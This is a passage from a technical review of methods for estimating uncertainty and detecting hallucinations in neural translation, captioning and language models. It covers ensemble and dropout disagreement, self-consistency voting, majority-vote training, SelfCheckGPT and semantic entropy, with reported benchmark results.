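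They then mixed German sentences with Dutch ones. Dutch shares many words with German, but the network had never learned to translate it. The score separated the two languages well, and much better than the network's own probabilities did. On familiar German text, with plenty of training data, the score had no clear advantage.

### Comparing translations as text

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether variation among a network's translations of the same sentence could predict translation quality for that sentence. They took sentences from Wikipedia in six language pairs and had professional translators rate each machine translation from 0 to 100. For each sentence, they ran the translation network 30 times with dropout on. They then used Meteor, a program that compares wording, to calculate the average similarity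 of the 435 pairs of outputs.

The network's normal translation of an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika was "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." With dropout on, its translations varied widely. Some replaced the candle with a penny or a carpenter, or the thread with a bullet, and one mentioned a chicken's gavel and a coffin. For an Estonian sentence that the network translated well, the versions were nearly identical, with only harmless changes such as "gap" for "split".

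The table shows how closely three scores correlated with the human ratings: the length-normalised probability from a normal run, the average of that probability over the dropout runs, and the similarity of the texts.

| Language pair | Normal probability | Dropout probability | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Nepali–English | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Estonian–English | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
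| Romanian–English | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| English–German | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| English–Chinese | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Text similarity predicted translation quality better than the normal probability in five of the six language pairs, and it was the best of the three scores for the two languages with the least training data. All the scores did poorly on English–German, where most translations were good and there was little variation in quality to predict. A low similarity score doesn't always reflect a gap in what the network learned, because a sentence with several good translations can produce varied wording even if every version is right.

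Fomicheva and colleagues also compared dropout with an ensemble of four separately trained networks, using 400 Estonian sentences. They scored translations by probability instead of text similarity. The scores' correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for one network, 0.53 with dropout and 0.54 for the ensemble. With so few sentences, the gap between the last two is too small to show which method is better. The ensemble's translations were rated slightly higher, with an average of 61 against 59.

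In the same test, they generated translations from one unaltered network by random sampling. The probability of a sampled translation correlated with its rating at 0.53, but the average rating fell to 42. They scored each translation separately and did not check whether several samples agreed.

The text-similarity method is an intermediate step between ensembles and sampling checks. It compares several outputs from one trained model, as a sampling check does, but its outputs vary because each run uses different weights, while a sampling check keeps the weights fixed. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) adapted the method to hallucinations, proposing to detect translations unrelated to their source by comparing a translation with ten versions generated with dropout.

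### Disagreement and hallucination

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, directly studied the link between predictive uncertainty and hallucination. At each step, they divided the possible next tokens into those the input supports and those it does not. The probability of a hallucination is the total probability of the unsupported tokens. Entropy rises when probability spreads over either group, so it is an imperfect guide. For example, a network captioning a photo of a horse might give "horse" and "pony" equal probability, which produces high entropy but little risk of hallucination. If it instead gives "zebra" a probability of 0.99, entropy is low, but the network will almost certainly hallucinate.

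They tested four designs of captioning network on a standard collection of photographs and checked whether the objects in each caption were in the picture. All four designs were more likely to hallucinate objects when the entropy was higher. They also labelled about 400 captions per design by hand to check the verbs. Between 0% and 3% of the verbs were wrong for the picture at the lowest entropy level, compared with between 22% and 44% at the highest.

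Next, they trained five networks of each design and split the entropy into aleatoric uncertainty (the networks' average entropy) and epistemic uncertainty (their disagreement). The table shows how each part correlates with hallucination.

| Captioning network | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| BUTD | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Att2In | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.13 |

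Disagreement predicted hallucination better for every design, though only barely for the first. All the correlations are weak. The highest, 0.36, means that disagreement accounts for about 13% of the variation in whether a token was hallucinated. But correlations with rare events tend to be low even when a score ranks cases well, and only about 5.5% of the objects in the BUTD captions were hallucinated. An AUROC would have shown more clearly how well disagreement detected hallucinations.

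Xiao and Wang also used uncertainty to change what the networks wrote. Ordinary beam search keeps the partial sentences with the highest log probability. Their *uncertainty-aware beam search* subtracts a penalty, so a candidate's score becomes

log P(candidate | input) − λ × uncertainty

where a larger λ gives uncertainty more weight. In one example, a moderate penalty on disagreement changed a caption about a vase of flowers on a table, removing the table, which was not there, and adding that the flowers were white.

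In the BUTD captions, the strongest penalty on disagreement reduced the share of hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%, while the captions mentioned 11% fewer objects overall. The strongest penalty on aleatoric uncertainty reduced the share only to 4.1%. It also turned 28% of the captions into generic statements, compared with under 5% for the penalty on disagreement. Some of these statements said, for example, that there was no image to describe. Xiao and Wang suggest that penalising aleatoric uncertainty pushes a network towards predictable words whatever the picture shows.

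They also studied networks that turned Wikipedia tables into sentences. They ranked the sentences by average entropy, without separating its two parts, and had people judge the top, middle and bottom 5%. The tables supported 41% of the high-entropy sentences, 79% of the middle group and 99% of the low-entropy ones. The high-entropy sentences were also much less fluent, so the score was partly detecting bad writing in general.

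Penalising disagreement did less for this task. With a light penalty, the share of faithful sentences rose from 79% to 84%, but fluency fell from 92% to 83%. With a heavier penalty, the share of faithful sentences was 80% and fluency was 73%. Each figure comes from 100 sentences, so the five-point rise in faithful sentences could be due to chance.

The networks in these experiments were small by later standards, and each did only one task. The larger of the two translation networks that Fathullah and colleagues used had only 271 million parameters. It was practical to train five or ten networks of this size, but the results may not carry over to much larger models that answer questions on any subject.

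## Why did votes among one model's samples replace votes among models?

Votes among one model's samples replaced votes among models because they needed no extra training, worked with models that researchers could reach only through a text interface, and made answers much more accurate. *Self-consistency*, the method that made them popular, samples several reasoning paths from one model and takes the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed it to improve accuracy on reasoning problems, and its use as a warning of error came second.

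### How self-consistency works

Self-consistency builds on *chain-of-thought prompting*, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before its answer. It has four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, followed by the new question. Wang and colleagues used eight examples for most arithmetic problems.
2. Sample several complete responses, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
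3. Extract the final answer from each response, for example the number after "The answer is", and set the reasoning aside.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

Researchers usually call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer.

One test question described a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asked for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to arrive at the same answer even when the steps differ, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers.

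A vote can beat greedy decoding because many paths may lead to the same answer. Suppose greedy decoding follows a single path, which ends in 40, while thousands of other paths end in 25. Each of those paths is improbable, but together they have a probability of 60%. Sampling estimates the total probability of each answer, so a vote will usually choose 25.

Wang and colleagues tested four language models, including two versions of GPT-3, with 40 samples per question. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems.

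| Model | One greedy answer | Vote among 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The method spread because it produced gains of this size without any training, though these models are now obsolete. Wang and colleagues suggested starting with five or ten samples, which usually gave most of the benefit.

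They also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of the response. PaLM scored 74.1% this way, about the same as with a plain count, which needs only the text of the responses. The weighting made little difference because PaLM gave right and wrong responses similar probabilities.

### The comparison with real ensembles

Wang and colleagues called self-consistency a "self-ensemble" of a single model and compared it with ensembles of different models. On GSM8K, they took a vote among two or three models, using one greedy answer from each. The middle column below shows the plain average of the models' individual scores.

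| Models | Average of members' accuracy | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA and PaLM | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| PaLM and GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| LaMDA and GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| All three | 29.4% | 33.3% |

The ensembles that included PaLM scored between 33% and 37%, while 40 samples from PaLM alone scored 74.4%. The ensembles also scored lower than a single greedy answer from PaLM.

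Sampling's win is less decisive than it looks, because the ensembles had little chance. When two models vote and disagree, the result is a tie. If a coin toss settles each tie, the pair is right whenever both models are right and half the time when only one is, so its accuracy is the average of the two models' accuracies. The two-model results are all close to that average. With three models, two much weaker ones could still outvote PaLM, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the weaker models lowered the result.

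The comparison also used 40 responses for self-consistency but only two or three for the ensembles, so it can't isolate the effect of independent training. A fairer test would compare 40 samples from one model with 40 samples spread across several separately trained models of similar accuracy.

Another of their experiments did keep the number of responses equal. Giving PaLM 40 different sets of worked examples and taking one greedy answer for each raised accuracy only from 56.5% to 58.9%. Sampling 40 responses with a single set gave 74.4%, and sampling with all the different sets gave 75.4%. Most of the gain came from sampling the reasoning rather than varying the prompt.

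### Cost and access

A fair test would have required training several models of PaLM's size. PaLM had about 2,000 times as many parameters as the larger of Fathullah and colleagues' translation networks, and its developers trained it on 780 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Training a second PaLM would therefore take as much computation as generating 40 responses of 100 tokens each for nearly 600 million questions.

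Because of this cost, Kuhn and colleagues sampled a single model in 2023, although they wrote that ensembling "would probably improve performance". They also avoided measuring epistemic uncertainty through mutual information, which is hard to estimate for very large models. They compared their method against, among others, a single-model version of Malinin and Gales's ensemble entropy and a text-similarity score based on Fomicheva and colleagues', with ordinary samples in place of the dropout runs.

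Access was also a constraint, because training more copies of a model or leaving dropout on requires control of the model. In 2022, researchers outside Google could not use PaLM or LaMDA, and they could use GPT-3 only through an interface that accepted and returned text, which is all that self-consistency requires.

Companies have since restricted access further, including to temperature settings and token probabilities. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 also reasons before answering by default but omits the text of that reasoning from its response, though users still pay for it. Counting final answers still works, but each sample costs more than its visible text alone would.

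The cost of training is a good reason not to build an ensemble from scratch. But a developer can also compare models that different companies have already trained and pay only for the answers, so training cost is a much weaker reason to avoid that approach.

### How much voting helps newer models

Voting adds little when a model already gets nearly everything right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose from 98% with one response to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. That gain of 1.6 percentage points removed four-fifths of the errors. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was tested on 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Using 20 samples raised its accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question. Loo acknowledges that both benchmarks may be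 too easy to show where voting still helps.

Small models have more room to improve through voting. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a vote among 16 samples raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K from 70.1% to 80.9%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 90.1% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 67.9% to 74.4% on MATH-500.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that a vote among eight samples raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.1 points for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 3.5 points for other models. The vote removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so reasoning models gained less because they made fewer errors without it.

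Althoubi then used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Matching wrong answers are harder to outvote, which should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

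Some researchers have tried to improve on a plain vote count. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) gives more weight to responses in which the model was more confident and discards the least confident ones. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote. The tests did not cover discarding responses, which may still help.

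The plain vote remains a standard baseline. *PoTRE* (2026) compares its own reasoning method with votes among 8 and 16 samples. For long financial answers, which rarely match word for word, it uses a language model to find the most common answer by meaning.

### When the most likely answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. More votes make the result worse:

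| Number of votes | Chance that the winning answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 21 | 97% |
| 41 | 99.6% |

The arithmetic is the same as for five networks that are each wrong 60% of the time. Because the samples are independent draws, the vote greatly reduces the randomness of sampling and leaves the model's most probable answer, which is wrong in this case.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, points out that a vote among a model's samples can still produce the right answer when each sample has only a 30% chance of being right, provided the wrong answers are diverse. If the remaining 70% probability were split evenly among 70 wrong answers, a vote among 41 samples would be right more than 99% of the time.

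Voting among one model's samples often does harm on hard multiple-choice questions, where wrong samples have few options to spread across. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote among 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the remaining questions outweighed the losses.

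A wrong majority can do more lasting damage if developers train a model on it. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used votes to train models on questions without known answers. Their method takes 64 samples, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and rewards the responses that match it. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%.

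Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through this kind of training. Across three models and two benchmarks, they classed 0.7% of problems as newly learned and 21.6% as degraded. Most of the improvement came from answering more reliably on problems the model could already solve. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting worse at or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Researchers are still working out when such votes are safe to train on. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies prompts for which the winning answer may change if the model is sampled again.

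### From better answers to a warning of error

A vote produces both a winning answer and the share of samples that chose it. Wang and colleagues found that this share was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They proposed using low agreement as a sign of low confidence, and wrote that this gives a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". The finding was a side result in a paper about accuracy, but anyone already sampling could use it with no extra work.

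Developers now use agreement to decide what to do next. *COMED* (2026), a method for combining several language models, samples one model first and can call on others only if the samples disagree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears. The rule used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

Wang and colleagues could count votes only when answers came from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. They noted that the approach could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to tell whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, a method that checks a response against other samples, later compared open-ended answers in this way to detect hallucinations.

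The level of agreement can be useful even when voting picks the wrong answer. In the 70% example, taking more samples makes the wrong answer almost certain to win, but its share of the votes stays near 70% and the entropy near 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. A system that treats a 70–30 split as a warning can decline to answer or look for more evidence instead of returning the winner.

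Low agreement among a model's samples is a much weaker warning of error than Wang and colleagues' result on GSM8K might suggest. Ding analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. Agreement correlated positively with the most common answer being right in all 12 comparisons, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. For every model, the correlation was higher on AIME problems, which have a thousand possible answers, than on the four-option GPQA questions. On GPQA, the largest model, GPT-4.1, had the highest agreement among its samples but the lowest correlation. When at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

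## How do sampling checks detect hallucinations, and how well?

Sampling checks detect hallucinations by measuring how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. On short factual questions, semantic entropy, the best-known check, ranks a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 80% of the time.

For open-ended answers, a check needs a way to tell whether two texts agree. Researchers published two solutions in 2023. SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of a response with other responses sampled from the model, and semantic entropy groups whole answers by meaning.

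### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed a check that needs only the text of a model's responses. They reasoned that a model that has learned about a person will repeat the same facts in every response, while invented facts will change from one response to the next. The check has four steps:

1. Generate a main response at temperature 0.
2. Sample 20 further responses to the same prompt at temperature 1.
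3. Compare each sentence of the main response with each of the 20 samples.
4. Average the 20 comparisons into a score for the sentence, usually between 0 (the samples support it) and 1 (they contradict it).

One way to make the comparison is with an entailment classifier, a small language model that judges whether one text implies another. It gives each pair of texts three raw scores, for entailment, contradiction and neither. SelfCheckGPT uses two of them:

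P(contradict | sentence i, sample n) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)]

Here z_c is the raw score for contradiction and z_e the raw score for entailment. The sentence's final score is the average over all N samples:

S(i) = (1/N) Σ_n P(contradict | sentence i, sample n)

If 12 of the 20 samples give 0.9 and the other 8 give 0.1, the sentence scores 0.58. Because the formula leaves out the "neither" score, a sample that never mentions the fact can still count against the sentence. For example, if the classifier gives 96% to "neither", 3% to contradiction and 1% to entailment, that sample scores 0.75.

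Manakul and colleagues also tried four other comparisons:

- **BERTScore** measures the similarity of two sentences from a language model's internal representations of their words. The check finds the closest sentence in each sample.
- **Question answering** generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them from the main response and from each sample, and counts the mismatches.
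- **Word frequency** counts how often each word of the sentence occurs across all the responses and scores the sentence by its rarest word.
- **Prompting** asks a large language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

SelfCheckGPT tested its sampling checks on Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote about 238 subjects, most of them people. All 1,908 sentences were labelled by hand. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% contained some false information, and 40% were entirely invented.

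The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the check flags. The area is roughly the average precision as the check flags more and more sentences. A random ranking gives an area equal to the share of wrong sentences, which was 73.0% here. The table also shows results for a harder test, finding the entirely invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its human rating.

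| Method | Wrong sentences | Invented sentences (harder test) | Correlation for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 0.61 |
| Word frequency | 85.6 | 41.0 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
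| Prompting | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |

Entailment and prompting were clearly the best at finding wrong sentences. The other three comparisons did worse on this test than looking up GPT-3's least probable token, which needs no extra samples but does need access to token probabilities. Prompting also required the most computation, with one query for every pair of sentence and sample, or about 38,000 for this dataset. Manakul and colleagues therefore suggested entailment as the more practical choice.

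Precision falls when fewer sentences are wrong, so these figures would be lower on more accurate text. The harder test is probably a better guide to ordinary use, and even prompting reached only 53.2 on it.

The researchers then replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With prompting, the area for all wrong sentences hardly changed (93.6), but the area on the harder test rose to 65.3. GPT-3's own samples were nearly as useful as a reliable source for finding errors in general, but much less useful for identifying the worst sentences in a partly accurate passage.

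### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores individual sentences, while semantic entropy gives each question a single score, the entropy of its sampled answers after they are grouped by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Both directions matter because a specific statement implies a vaguer one. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so the two belong in separate groups. The classifier that tests for implication receives the question along with each answer, because the single word "Paris" would not imply anything without it.

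The method compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If the answer matches none of them, it starts a new group. This takes fewer two-way tests than comparing every pair, which would take 45 for ten answers.

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", there would be nothing to group and the entropy would stay at 0.94. Without grouping, the entropy is the same in both cases, even though the model is much less certain about the city in the second.

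### Estimating the entropy from samples

The 2023 formula for estimating semantic entropy averaged the logarithms of the group probabilities:

SE ≈ −(1/K) Σ_k ln p(C_k)

where K is the number of groups found and p(C_k) is the total probability of the answers in group k. For the Paris example, this gives −½ × (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) = 1.20, far above the true value of 0.33 and even above 0.69, the maximum for two groups. The formula gives the unlikely "London" as much weight as "Paris".

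In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) found this problem in the 2023 code, which took a plain average that included each group only once. A plain average is correct if it includes one term per sample, because likely meanings then come up more often. With nine samples of Paris and one of London, the correct average is 0.33.

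Farquhar and colleagues use a different formula in their 2024 *Nature* paper. They first rescale the group probabilities so that they sum to one, then weight each logarithm by its group's share:

P_k = p(C_k) / Σ_j p(C_j)

SE ≈ −Σ_k P_k ln P_k

This gives 0.33 for the Paris example. The rescaling is necessary because the researchers use length-normalised probabilities, which can add up to more than one. They also introduced a *discrete* version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. This version sets P_k to the fraction of samples in group k, so it needs only text.

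In a blog post about the change, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that the new formula worked much better, although the two should have the same expected value. The expected values are the same if the old formula averages over samples, but not if it averages over groups. They also reported fixing token-handling bugs that had made their 2023 results much worse.

Aichberger and colleagues use the same correction, except that they leave the probabilities inside the logarithm unscaled. They tested it on OPT, a family of open models Meta released in 2022. The table shows the AUROC for the 30-billion-parameter model with ten answers per question.

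| Dataset | 2023 formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| CoQA (questions about a supplied passage) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The correction made a small difference on CoQA and TriviaQA, the two datasets that Kuhn and colleagues had used, which may be why the problem was easy to miss. On TruthfulQA, where the answers are whole sentences, the old formula did worse than chance. The correction greatly improved results there, and the large improvement also appeared with a different grading method.

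### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and maths word problems. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors when they could look up the answers. GPT-4 graded each main answer against a reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

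| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.10. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well.

The trained classifier uses a model's internal state to predict whether the model's answer is right. It learned from labelled examples and performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so it avoids this problem.

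P(True), a rival method that Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, also starts by sampling several answers. It then shows them to the model as brainstormed ideas and asks whether the main answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true". Farquhar and colleagues included up to 20 solved examples in the prompt. P(True) improved with model size, and they thought it might become competitive for very capable models.

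An AUROC of 0.79 still leaves many errors undetected. Part of the shortfall comes from errors that the model repeats consistently across samples, so Farquhar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

### Mistakes in grouping

Other errors come from the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their classifier's decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were right on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The 2024 tests on short answers used GPT-3.5 for this step because its decisions agreed well with human raters' decisions.

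Wrongly splitting answers into separate groups makes a model look more uncertain than it is. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some sampled answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

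When the system wrongly groups answers with different meanings, it hides the model's uncertainty. In one case, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The two phrases are often close enough in meaning, but this question depends on the difference. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that developers check some groupings from their own application before relying on the method.

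Grouping becomes harder as answers get longer, because two long answers almost always differ in some detail. If all ten answers land in separate groups, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, whether the main answer is right or wrong, so the score can't be used to identify risky questions.

### Long texts

Farquhar and colleagues break long texts into single claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false.

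Resampling a whole sentence doesn't work well, because the model may write about the person's family one time and their career the next. The method instead asks questions about each claim:

1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times.
4. The method computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim.
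5. It averages the entropy over the six questions.

If the claim agrees with only two of the three new answers, the entropy for that question is 0.56. If all four differ, it is 1.39. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, so when more than half the answers contained terms such as "unknown" or "not available", the method set the uncertainty to its maximum.

The grouping rule is looser here. Two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other, so a year and a full date can end up in the same group.

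Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly better for choosing which claims to keep once a system had rejected the most doubtful 20%. Most of the method's mistakes came from the second step, because some questions missed the point of the claim. The procedure also takes a lot of compute because it needs 18 new answers for every claim. The results cover only 21 biographies from a single model, so they are weaker evidence than those on short answers.

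### Measuring similarity without groups

Some methods measure how similar two answers are instead of deciding only whether they match. The simplest is lexical similarity, which averages the overlap in wording between every pair of samples, much as Fomicheva and colleagues did with translations. It takes little compute, but it counts rephrasing as disagreement even when the meaning is the same.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed a method in 2023 that uses degrees of similarity in meaning. It treats the samples as points in a network and connects each pair with a link whose strength runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning). It then calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network, called the normalised graph Laplacian. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the score as

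U = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

where λ_k are the eigenvalues. The result acts as a count of distinct meanings that doesn't have to be a whole number. With only two answers of similarity s, and each answer fully similar to itself, it works out as 2/(1 + s). Identical meanings give 1, unrelated meanings give 2, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 1.33.

When the samples fall into clean groups, the score ignores the size of the groups. It is 2 whether nine answers are Paris and one is London or the answers split evenly between the two. Semantic entropy is 0.33 for the nine-to-one split and 0.69 for the even split.

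Simply counting the distinct meanings among a model's sampled answers detects wrong answers fairly well. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests with ten samples per question, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 3.9 distinct meanings on the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.9 on those it got right. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, at 0.66 compared with 0.77.

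### How many samples are enough?

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. SelfCheckGPT with prompting correlated with human ratings at 0.78 when it used 20 samples and 0.76 when it used four. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues used ten in their main experiments. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe "5 or so" as plenty and estimate that the method, including the comparisons, takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

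The right number of samples depends on how small an uncertainty the check needs to detect. Suppose a model has two possible answers, one more likely than the other. The table shows the chance that the less likely answer never appears in the samples, in which case the check gives no warning.

| Samples | Alternative has probability 0.4 | Alternative has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 59% |
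| 10 | 0.6% | 35% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 12% |

Five samples usually reveal high uncertainty but miss slight uncertainty more often than not. Missing slight uncertainty is often acceptable, since an answer with a probability of 0.9 is more likely to be right than one with a probability of 0.6. But the most probable answer can still be wrong, and then a different answer among the samples would have been the only sign of the error.

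Aichberger and colleagues searched for these alternatives directly instead of waiting for them to appear by chance. Their method finds the word that matters most to an answer's meaning, replaces it with another plausible word, and lets the model finish the sentence. For example, if the model answered that Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity, the method might change "Einstein" to "Schweitzer". The model may then continue as if Schweitzer had proposed the theory if it is uncertain, or write that Einstein proposed it, not Schweitzer, if it is confident.

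In one test, a model answered that the Declaration of Independence was signed on 4 July 1776. Five ordinary samples all repeated this wrong date. The first targeted replacement produced the correct date, 2 August 1776.

On the CoQA questions, the method found 74% more distinct meanings than ordinary sampling did with ten answers. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, it raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA but by at most 0.01 on CoQA and TriviaQA. The method needs token probabilities and control over the partly written answer, so it cannot be used with models that only accept a question and return text.

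### Comparisons and combined scores

Later comparisons support sampling checks but don't agree on which one is best. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested three types of score on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The first type compared a main answer with 15 further samples, and the second used only the main answer's token probabilities. For the third, a language model judged whether the answer was correct without seeing any samples.

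The table gives results for Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. The F1 figures measure success at identifying right answers, combining precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. F1 depends on how many answers are right, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Each of the first three columns shows the best-performing score of its type.

| Dataset | Sampling | Token probabilities | Judge | Weighted combination |
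|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense, multiple choice) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (science, multiple choice) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Sampling scores outperformed token probabilities in every row, but often only slightly. On NQ-Open, the probability of the least likely token worked almost as well as 15 extra samples, without requiring any extra generation. This makes it a serious alternative to sampling where a provider reveals token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy was the best sampling score on four datasets, and an entailment score similar to SelfCheckGPT's was the best on the other two.

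The judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, did poorly. Their AUROC on SVAMP was at most 0.51, about the same as chance. Bouchard and Chauhan note, however, that newer models may be better judges. They also built the toolkit they tested, although other groups developed most of its individual scores. Wang and Zhang likewise found no overall winner when they compared 24 black-box methods in 2026.

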